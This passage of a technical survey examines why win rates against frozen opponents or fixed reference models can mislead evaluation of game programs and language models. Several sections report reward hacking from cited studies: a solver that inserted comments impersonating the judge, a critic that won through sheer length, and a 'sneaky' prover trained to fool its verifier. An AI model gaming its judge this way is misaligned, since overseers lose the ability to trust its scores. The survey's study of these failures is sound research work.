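In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. To find out whether competition improves reasoning in general, they also tested the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies against fixed opponents: a player that moved at random and two frozen language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

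| Training step | Trained against Gemini: win rate against Gemini | Trained by self-play: win rate against its own version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Self-play led to larger gains on the researchers' wider tests, although a developer who saw only these figures would probably choose to train against Gemini. Models trained against either frozen language model improved at first and then levelled off. Performance collapsed when models trained against the random player.

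Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits instead of continuing to learn. The rise alone doesn't establish this, because a model that was improving generally would also beat Gemini more often. The levelling-off on other tests is better evidence for their interpretation. The self-play figures near 50% are uninformative, as in other games. The three figures against Gemini are exact multiples of one eighth, so they may come from a small number of games.

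The researchers tested their self-play models against Gemini-2.0-Flash. Over six games, three of which were not used in training, the average win rate rose from 18.7% for the original model to 59.5% for the one trained on all three training games. This is good evidence of broad improvement, because the opponent played no part in training, but results varied widely between games. A standard instruction-tuned model averaged almost the same, 57.6%, but won 46% of its negotiation games, compared with 33% for the self-play model.

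In one game, the held-out opponent was too weak to be useful. The researchers trained three specialist models, each on a single game, and tested them on Pig Dice, where players choose whether to risk their points on another roll:

| Specialist's training game | Pig Dice win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Pig Dice win rate against the other two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 97.6% | 56.7% |
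| Kuhn poker | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Negotiation | 98.6% | 1.1% |

Against Gemini, the three specialists looked equally good, but the negotiation specialist lost almost every game to the other two.

A win rate can also fail to show damage to a model's abilities outside the game. Liu, Yu and colleagues' training method corrects for the advantages of each seat in a game. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. They say only that its game win rate was slower to rise at first, so a developer who tracked only the win rate might have had little warning.

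### Debaters rated against their own checkpoints

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, ran an early experiment in debate training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two copies of the model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on earlier debates, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

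To measure debating skill, the researchers held a round-robin tournament among checkpoints. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. They then fitted Elo ratings and converted them into a win rate against an average debater in the pool. The win rate rose from 31% before debate training to 67% at the end. The final model won 82.5% of debates against the model it had started from.

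All these opponents shared the same starting model and training data, so the result shows what Miconi calls historical progress. It doesn't show how the final model would do against debaters from another training run, human debaters, or a new model trained to beat it. It is also weak evidence that the model learned to answer its opponent's arguments, because the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could respond to the other, as after two-turn debates.

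Arnesen and colleagues also measured how often the judge chose the correct answer when a model debated a copy of itself. This measure is closer to the purpose of debate training than win rate, and it improved by four percentage points as the debater became more persuasive. For comparison, they trained a "consultant", which argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge agreed with the consultant from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

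The researchers helped explain the difference by showing the same models' arguments to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The models' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across debate checkpoints, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Part of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge they had trained with. The debaters also used nearly twice as many quoted words as before training. The consultants used fewer, but their results varied so much that the decline was barely significant.

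Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested debate with much more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both as a solver, answering hard mathematics problems, and as a critic, arguing that the solutions were wrong. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed frozen during training.

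The self-play win rate could not show whether either side was still learning, so the researchers also matched each checkpoint against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent gains, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

These comparisons are good evidence of when learning stalled, especially because the solver's accuracy levelled off at about the same time. They are weaker evidence against cycling, because a slow cycle can take much longer than 5% of a run, as it did in Nolfi and Floreano's robots. Matches between the latest solver and the earliest critics would help to rule out a slow cycle, and would also show whether the solver had lost the ability to withstand old criticisms.

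In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also trained the solver against frozen critics. The results were similar to or worse than those from training with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. This agrees with the *SPIRAL* results, although neither experiment shows that a large and varied pool of frozen opponents would fail in the same way.

### Provers trained against a frozen verifier

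*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method developed at OpenAI in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, checks them. The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with incorrect solutions when its role is "sneaky".

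In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions by provers from earlier rounds, then froze it and trained the prover against it. They reset both models to their original weights at the start of the next round, so only the verifier's training data changed, now including the latest prover's solutions.

The verifier's score served as a win rate, and it rose steadily for both roles within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy generally improved at first but fell towards the end of each round, even as its solutions kept becoming more convincing. The researchers suggest that this happened because the two roles shared one set of weights. A developer who watched only the frozen verifier's score would have kept training past the point where the helpful prover's accuracy peaked.

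Progress across rounds was more encouraging, since the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. To check this result, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers using three reward rules. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, none of these provers could fool it within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept fooling it until the fourth numbered round. But under one of the alternative reward rules, the training needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

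The ideal verifier would reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks are far from a complete test of this and that no simple complete test exists. To see whether the training helped human judges, they asked people to check solutions under a time limit. People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds progressed, which the verifier's scores could not have shown.

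A failed attack is again hard to interpret. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reproduces this training with different models and some changes to the method. In round 4, the sneaky prover had still not matched the helpful prover's verifier score after eight passes through the training data, so the researchers stopped there. The verifier may have become robust, or the prover may have got stuck, as several of the adversaries trained against KataGo did.

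### Comparing answers with one reference model

Most uses of language models have no winner, so developers often create a contest by comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, compare every new model with one fixed reference model. AlpacaEval 2.0 works as follows:

1. The new model answers a fixed set of 805 prompts.
2. The benchmark pairs each answer with a stored answer from the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, and puts the two in random order.
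3. A judge model, typically also GPT-4 Turbo, chooses the better answer or gives a probability that each is better.
4. The new model's win rate is its average result over all the prompts.

*SP^2DPO* (2026), which tests a method of training models on preferences between answers, uses this procedure. Arena-Hard works similarly. The paper that introduced it, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), used an older version of GPT-4 as the reference. These references have remained in use long after much stronger models appeared. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package for running such evaluations, still comes with stored answers from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

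The win rate of model $m$ against reference $r$ over $N$ prompts is

$$W_r(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(a_i(m),\, a_i(r)\big),$$

where $a_i(m)$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$ and $J$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer to the second. The prompts, the reference's answers and the judge all stay the same. The only thing that changes between one checkpoint and the next is $a_i(m)$, so the win rate is a fixed scoring rule for answers.

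The reference is a much more limited opponent than a frozen game program because its answer is the same whether the new model writes a careful explanation or a confident mistake. Even the frozen KataGo responded to every move, so an adversary that played badly elsewhere on the board could lose. The reference cannot point out a mistake, so the new model is penalized only if the judge notices it. A debate opponent, however, has a reason to look for the mistake and tell the judge about it.

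### When the judge is frozen too

Because the judge does not change, a model can raise its win rate by learning to produce the kinds of answers that judge scores highly. The best-known example is length, since judge models tend to score longer answers higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that uses a statistical model to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The correction reduced a measure of how much verbosity can change a model's score from 26% to 10%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

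The corrected win rate can also be inflated, though by less. Deliberately cutting short GPT-4's bad answers had no effect on the ordinary win rate but raised the corrected one by 8.5 points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length a model was told to aim for moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Developers who saw such a six-point rise between two checkpoints might reasonably think the model had improved, when only the length of its answers had changed.

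Training against a judge makes the problem worse, because it directly rewards the model for finding such preferences. Kenton and colleagues measured this in the version of their experiment with no critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge verdicts that accepted its answer, and the researchers separately checked its answers for correctness. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

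The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since nobody had trained the judge further, it performed worse only because the solutions it was reading had changed.

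Adding a learning critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but the researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers often have no correct answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

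However, an opponent that can reply may also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The main experiments therefore limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. Without that limit, the critic's rising win rate would have reflected the judge's preference for long arguments rather than the number of errors the critic found.

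Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic's high win rate can therefore accompany useful training for the solver, but it is poor evidence that the criticism is sound. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists judge exploitation among the unsolved problems in debate research and proposes using several judges.

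### How the reference can change the ranking

Even if the judge has no such weaknesses, the choice of reference can decide which model looks best. Suppose the judge compares each pair of answers fairly, and half the prompts are about mathematics and half about writing. Reference R is average at mathematics and terrible at writing. Reference S is the opposite.

| Model | Against R: mathematics | Against R: writing | Against R: overall | Against S: mathematics | Against S: writing | Against S: overall |
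|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The models rank A, B, C against R and C, B, A against S. Every model beats R at writing, so the writing prompts cannot separate the models, and the ranking against R depends entirely on mathematics. The ranking against S depends entirely on writing. If the models played one another and log-odds were additive within each subject, A and C would each beat the other half the time and beat B about 52% of the time. The 20-point gaps in the overall columns come almost entirely from the choice of reference.

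The choice of reference also matters during training. Suppose a developer's successive checkpoints were C, B and A because the model was getting better at mathematics and worse at writing. Its win rate would rise from 70% to 90% against R but fall from 90% to 70% against S.

A judge with circular preferences can produce the same problem without any difference between subjects. Suppose it prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. With A as the reference, C ranks first and B last, but with B as the reference, A ranks first and C last. Such cycles arise in Go from the rules and the players' strategies, whereas here they can come from the judge, for instance because it favors accuracy in one comparison and style in the next.

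### How often judges' preferences are circular

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for circular preferences on AlpacaEval's prompts. They chose four groups of three models, with different gaps in ability, and had a judge compare the three models' answers to each prompt in pairs. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

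| Gaps between the three models | Non-transitive judgments by GPT-4 Turbo | Non-transitive judgments by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than a coin. On over 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent, but it was least consistent when the models being compared were of similar ability. Successive checkpoints of one model usually have similar abilities too, so a judge may be less reliable when developers use it to choose between them.

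Answer order explains only part of the problem. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were still sometimes circular on prompts where swapping the order made no difference. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced this judge's circular preferences by 17% to 44%, depending on the group of models.

Changing the judge's instructions helped less. Adding a checklist of criteria helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but made its preferences more circular, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes contradictory comparisons from the data used to train judge models.

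Xu and colleagues then compared 20 models with one another, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They found no cycles after averaging over all the prompts, but the win rates were not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. An Elo-type rating would therefore predict that GPT-4 Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. With Claude 3 Opus as the reference, GPT-4 Turbo ranks above GPT-4o, although the two tied when compared directly.

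The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, producing 20 rankings. Only four models had the same rank in all of them. On average, about 12 models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings. These figures don't measure how far the others moved, and many may have swapped places with a close neighbour. Chance probably also contributed, because with 805 prompts the standard error of a win rate can be nearly two percentage points. The results are strong evidence against relying on small differences in rank, but they don't mean that a strong model could come last under a different reference.

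### What a round robin recovers

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results. They tested it by comparing its ranking with Chatbot Arena's. One of their measures, the Kendall correlation, depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the published correlations translate into the following numbers of disagreements with Chatbot Arena:

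| Method | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | 35 pairs | 17 pairs |
| Round robin | 30 pairs | 13 pairs |

The round robin corrected five pairs without the length correction and four with it, while the length correction removed 18 disagreements from the fixed-reference ranking. On this benchmark, the judge's preference for long answers therefore distorted the ranking more than the choice of reference did.

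The main objection to a round robin is the number of comparisons it needs. Adding a model to a leaderboard takes one set of comparisons with a fixed reference, but a round robin takes one set for every model already on the leaderboard. The researchers therefore also tested a tournament that works like a binary search. It matches a new model against an opponent of middling strength, updates the new model's rating, and picks the next opponent close to that rating. For a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes about five sets of comparisons, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from the full round robin.

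Like OpenAI's rule for choosing Dota 2 opponents, this tournament with fewer matches may miss an unexpected loss to a much weaker model. A round robin would include that comparison, but its average can still favor models that beat near-duplicates in the pool. It also uses the same judge in every match, so a model that has learned to produce answers that judge favors will do well against all its opponents.

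## When a win rate against frozen opponents is good evidence

Developers keep using frozen opponents partly because the alternatives take so much compute. A team can play 400 games with every checkpoint, which is enough to measure a win rate near 50% to within about five percentage points. By comparison, Timbers and colleagues ran 68 specialized processors for a day to train an adversary against one of their own board-game programs. Few teams would have the compute to do that for every checkpoint.

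A win rate against frozen opponents is also good for detecting a collapse in performance, because the opponents stay the same. If a system won 90% of 400 games last week and wins 60% of 400 against the same opponents this week, neither chance nor stronger opposition can explain the drop.

A low win rate is more conclusive than a high one. In a symmetric game with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, a system with a win rate of $w$ against any one opponent has an exploitability of at least $1-2w$, because a best response does at least as well as that opponent. Sampling error aside, a 30% win rate against one old checkpoint proves that exploitability is at least 0.4, while a 95% win rate against it sets no upper limit on exploitability.

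A modest fall in the average is harder to interpret. In the earlier example where half the pool always plays Rock, a player that switches from always playing Paper to playing all three moves equally often lowers its average from 62.5% to 50% but becomes unexploitable.

A high win rate against a frozen pool tells developers something about opponents outside the pool only if they have reason to think that a system that beats the pool will also beat those other opponents. In many games they do, because skill matters more than style.

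### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and widest at middling skill. It narrows again near the top, because few strategies are that good and the result depends mostly on skill. If this is right, a win rate against frozen opponents becomes more trustworthy as the players improve, because a modest pool of opponents can cover the few styles that remain.

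"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles of strategies exist. In Go, for example, each player can use its early moves on its own half of the board to signal an identification number about 1,000 bits long. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that determines who should win, and the other player resigns. The designer of the strategies can fill in this table in any way, so the strategies can form a cycle with at least $2^{1000}$ members. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the paper places them in the wide middle of the spinning top. The proof therefore supports the claim that the middle is wide, but the claim that the upper end is narrow depends on experiments.

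Those experiments covered nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For eight of them, the researchers created about 1,000 agents per game from standard search programs. They varied the search depth and random seed, and added agents that tried to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents in it as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The size of each group measures how many styles coexist at that level. The groups were largest at intermediate strength and smaller among the strongest and weakest agents.

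Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training among these agents, which tests the average win rate more directly. Each simulation started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. To make the test harder, it always chose the weakest such agent. Small populations went round in cycles, but almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents. In these games, the average win rate against a large enough pool was a good guide to progress. In the purely cyclic disc game, no population size was enough.

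According to a theorem in the same paper, a pool is adequate if it contains every member of one group, because any agent that beats all of them must belong to a stronger group. Developers can rarely check this condition, since identifying a whole group would mean searching the entire game. The agent must also beat every member, so a high average win rate is not enough.

Human games appear to have the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers, with groups never much larger than 50. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found it in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Their method sorts players into rating bands and uses Elo's prediction when players from two bands never met. These gaps are most likely at extreme ratings, where there are few players. Because Elo's predictions are always transitive,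 the method may make both ends look narrower than they are.

The ninth game in the original study, StarCraft II, is weaker evidence. Its data came from AlphaStar's league, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the results describe the league and not necessarily the game. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that in this league, unlike in Hex, the number of cyclic relations correlates strongly with the agents' strength. This suggests the cycles do not simply fade as agents improve.

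Some games don't fit the spinning-top account. In Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the groups keep growing as strength increases, because good players have to mix more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker shows a similar pattern. The account therefore gives no reason to trust win rates in poker, where strong play also depends on mixing.

Even in games that fit the account, it compares groups of strategies. The best mixture of strategies from a stronger group at least breaks even against a weaker group, but one strategy from the stronger group can still lose every game to one from the weaker group. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs can beat are therefore compatible with the account, which supports using win rates as evidence of general skill but not of worst-case performance.

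### Self-play that did well by exploitability

Plain self-play looks hopeless in rock-paper-scissors, and for years researchers developed more complicated methods for games with hidden information because they expected it to fail. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2026) tested that expectation, using programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games. The games are Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. They have between 6 and 27 million information sets, far more than the small poker games researchers usually use for this purpose.

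The study compared seven training methods over 7,000 runs. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat moves that led to good results. With these, the learner played against its current self and received a bonus for varying its moves. The other four included methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. None of the four outperformed the policy-gradient methods, and most did much worse.

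Direct matches ranked the methods in much the same order as exploitability did. The three policy-gradient methods had win rates within two percentage points of 50% against one another and between 63% and 75% against the double oracle method. A developer who saw only these matches would have picked one of the less exploitable methods.

This agreement gives only limited support to win rates. Rudolph and colleagues used exploitability to select each method's entrants, so the matches do not show what would happen if a developer also selected them by win rate. The gaps between good and bad methods were also large, whereas successive checkpoints of one system usually differ much less. Rudolph and colleagues add that four of their five games are fairly similar, that they tested only one method from each of the three older families, and that longer training might change the order.

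The bonus for varied moves also matters. They warn that without something like it, self-play can produce players that are as exploitable as possible. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) found in *EMAgnet* that the bonus works less well when most options are useless, because it encourages useless moves as much as good ones. In one experiment, players of a variant of rock-paper-scissors had to cross a grid to reach the square for their chosen move, and forfeited if they missed it. With one schedule for reducing the bonus, self-play learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps, and with another it remained highly exploitable throughout. A method that instead pulled the network towards an average of its own earlier versions succeeded within 2 million steps.

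In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) tested self-play without any such correction, freezing each finished player and training a fresh adversary against it. Savcı's method, also called GARIP, pulls the learner towards a running average of its past versions, while an older method, R-NaD, pulls the learner towards a saved copy that is replaced at intervals. The table gives the adversary's win rate in three board games, so lower figures are better for the frozen player. Animal Shogi is a small relative of Japanese chess, played on a 3×4 board.

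| Training method | Connect Four | Othello | Animal Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 79% | 94% | 25% |
| GARIP | 43% | 55% | 43% |
| R-NaD | 44% | 67% | 52% |
| Fictitious self-play | 86% | 86% | 58% |

In Animal Shogi, plain self-play produced the player that was hardest to beat, and that player improved steadily. The adversary's win rate against it fell from 52% after 250 training updates to 35% after 500 and 28% after 1,000. In Connect Four, the adversary's win rate fell only from 90% to around 80% by the end. Connect Four is one of the games that fit the spinning top, so the shape alone does not guarantee that self-play will produce a robust player. These players did not search ahead and trained only briefly, so they may have been in the wide middle of the top.

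Savcı's explanation is that self-play cycles in Connect Four but not in Animal Shogi. The main evidence is how exploitability changed during training, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it directly. Matches between saved checkpoints would show whether later versions lost to earlier ones.

An adversary that wins only 25% of games has failed to find a best response, which would score at least 50% because it could copy the frozen player. The win rate measures how hard the player was to beat for an adversary with that much training. A steady fall from 52% to 28% is therefore good evidence that the player was improving, but not that its exploitability was close to zero.

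In Animal Shogi, direct matches again agreed with the adversary's results. Over 2,048 games per pairing, plain self-play beat GARIP by 59% to 40% and R-NaD by 67% to 32%, and GARIP beat R-NaD by 60% to 39%. But in limit hold'em, the more exploitable programs won the direct matches. The two measures are most likely to agree when one player is better in most situations, and to disagree when one sacrifices some strength against ordinary opponents to be harder for a specialist to beat.

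### The result against each opponent

The easiest addition to an average win rate is the individual results behind it, because developers have usually run the necessary games already. A table with one row per checkpoint and one column per opponent can reveal forgetting, cycles and duplicated opponents. However, each entry is based on far fewer games than the average, and the table doesn't cover opponents outside the pool.

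The lowest entry shows how the system does against its hardest known opponent. Chance tends to make this figure too low, as it does with AlphaStar's minimum win rate. For example, Lanctot and colleagues tested a player that chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability. No opponent can beat it on average, yet its worst result in the pool of 43 programs was a loss of 9.31 throws per match.

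Chance can account for most of that. The researchers averaged their 50 most recent evaluations. The result of a 1,000-throw match against a random player has a standard deviation of about 26, so an average over 50 matches has a standard error of about 3.7, and the largest of 43 such averages will typically be around 8. The researchers also suspect that their random number generators contributed. When they played 1,000 matches per pairing with a similar random program, its worst loss was only 1.2.

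An error bar for a single pairing does not correct this bias, because the developer picked the pairing after seeing the results. A simple solution is to use one set of games to find the hardest opponent, then play a second set against it and report only the second result. This gives a fair estimate for the chosen opponent, but it can still miss a slightly harder one that happened to do badly in the first set.

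A perfect record has a margin of error too. If a system loses each game with probability $p$, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through $n$ independent games without a loss. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. A system that loses none of 300 games against an opponent has, with 95% confidence, a loss rate of at most about 1% against that opponent.

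If it also loses none of 300 games against each of 20 opponents, its average loss rate across them is at most 0.05% with the same confidence. Its loss rate against any one of them could still be as high as 1%. The games must also be independent. Two programs that make no random choices will repeat the same game from the same starting position, so 300 repeats provide no more information than one game.

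A bound on a win rate applies only to the opponent that played the games. The first adversary used against KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the repaired version, which puts its win rate below about 0.3%, but the next adversary won every game.

### Held-out opponents with a different history

Opponents from outside the training run are most useful if they learned in different ways, because self-play programs can share weaknesses, as the Go programs did.

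Li and colleagues tested JiangJun, a xiangqi program that combines tree search with a population of saved policies, against several kinds of opponent. During training, JiangJun chooses opponents from an equilibrium mixture of that population. They chose this design after finding what looked like a cycle among three checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pairing played only around 100 games, so the 54% could easily be chance and the cycle may not be real.

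JiangJun's win rate against the AlphaZero-style program rose from 60% after 227,000 training steps to 85% after 726,000. It also won 96.4% of games against a program that imitated recorded games, and 99.41% of 5,119 games against people on the messaging service WeChat. These three kinds of opponent are quite different, so the results are good evidence that JiangJun plays xiangqi well in general.

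Win totals provide less information about rare weaknesses. JiangJun lost 27 of its games against people, but the totals do not show whether those losses had anything in common. If several came from the same line of play, an opponent who knew that line could use it repeatedly. Grouping the losses by opening or by player would be an easy way to look for such a pattern.

Held-out opponents also lose their value if developers use them to make decisions. A team that tests 50 checkpoints against the same held-out bots and keeps the best has selected for results against those bots, even though it never trained against them. The team can avoid this by keeping some opponents back until the final test.

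### A fresh adversary

The most direct way to look for an unknown weakness is to train an adversary to find one. Timbers and colleagues call their version an approximate best response. Before each move, the adversary simulates many continuations of the game. In games with hidden information, it uses the frozen system's known policy to infer which cards or dice that system probably has.

In two games small enough for an exact calculation, neural-network adversaries found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, they found 99% of what a best response could win from a player who acted at random, but only 69% of what it could win from a player who always called. Local best response, the one-step calculation from the poker tests, found 65% against the random player and 99% against the player who always called.

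The adversary's winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win, and a developer who doesn't know the exact figure can't tell how far below it they fall. Developers can raise this bound by running several different adversaries and reporting the best result, after playing the best adversary again to remove the effect of chance. Lanctot and colleagues ran eight learners against each rock-paper-scissors program for this reason.

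The bound can be very weak when the adversary fails. Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against checkpoints of their own AlphaZero-style chess program. The adversaries learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or later. The researchers think the adversaries failed because they never found a first win against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from, not because the program had become robust. Even with search, the program could not beat Stockfish above level 5, so it was far from unbeatable.

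One suggested remedy is to start the adversary from a network that has already learned to predict the results of the frozen program's games against itself. Another, which worked against KataGo, is to train the adversary against an early checkpoint and then against stronger ones. A report of a failed attack should therefore give the adversary's starting point, its training computation, and whether the same method succeeded against a weaker target. Success against a weaker target is necessary but not enough, since the adversary in the chess result had passed such a test.

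Li and colleagues used both a fixed opponent and fresh adversaries, and the two measures agreed. After about 150,000 training steps, an adversary won 8.41% of games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the AlphaZero-style program. They take this as evidence that JiangJun is closer to optimal play.

The comparison shows that JiangJun was harder for this kind of adversary to beat. But both figures are well below the 50% that a copy of the frozen program would achieve, so neither is a good estimate of exploitability. The adversaries were also trained with the standard AlphaZero method, and JiangJun already beat a program trained that way in 85% of games. An adversary could therefore do worse against JiangJun because JiangJun is stronger in general, even if it has no fewer hidden weaknesses.

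### When exploitability is the wrong target

All these additions are meant to bring the measurement closer to the worst case, which may never occur. Davis, Burch and Bowling, in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, object that exploitability does not account for how likely a system is to meet its worst-case opponent. They propose measuring a strategy against opponents that respond to it in a specified way, which need not be a perfect best response. For a poker program that will play strangers for an hour each, that may be a more realistic test than an adversary that knows its entire strategy.

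A program that is hard to exploit can also fail to take full advantage of weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues played an almost unexploitable Leduc hold'em program against a badly flawed one. It won comfortably, but gained only about 30% of what a best response could have won. In Lanctot and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tests, the unexploitable random player only broke even on average against the pool of 43 programs. Greenberg, which had the highest average score, would be a better choice against similar opponents.

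As with KataGo, the choice between the average and the worst case depends on who the system will face and what those opponents can learn about it. Lanctot and colleagues combine the two by taking a program's average score and subtracting its largest average loss to any opponent in the pool. By this measure, Phasenbott ranks below four programs with lower averages because its worst loss is so large. The researchers note that developers could weight the two numbers differently for different uses. Publishing the numbers separately lets readers choose weights to suit the opponents they expect.
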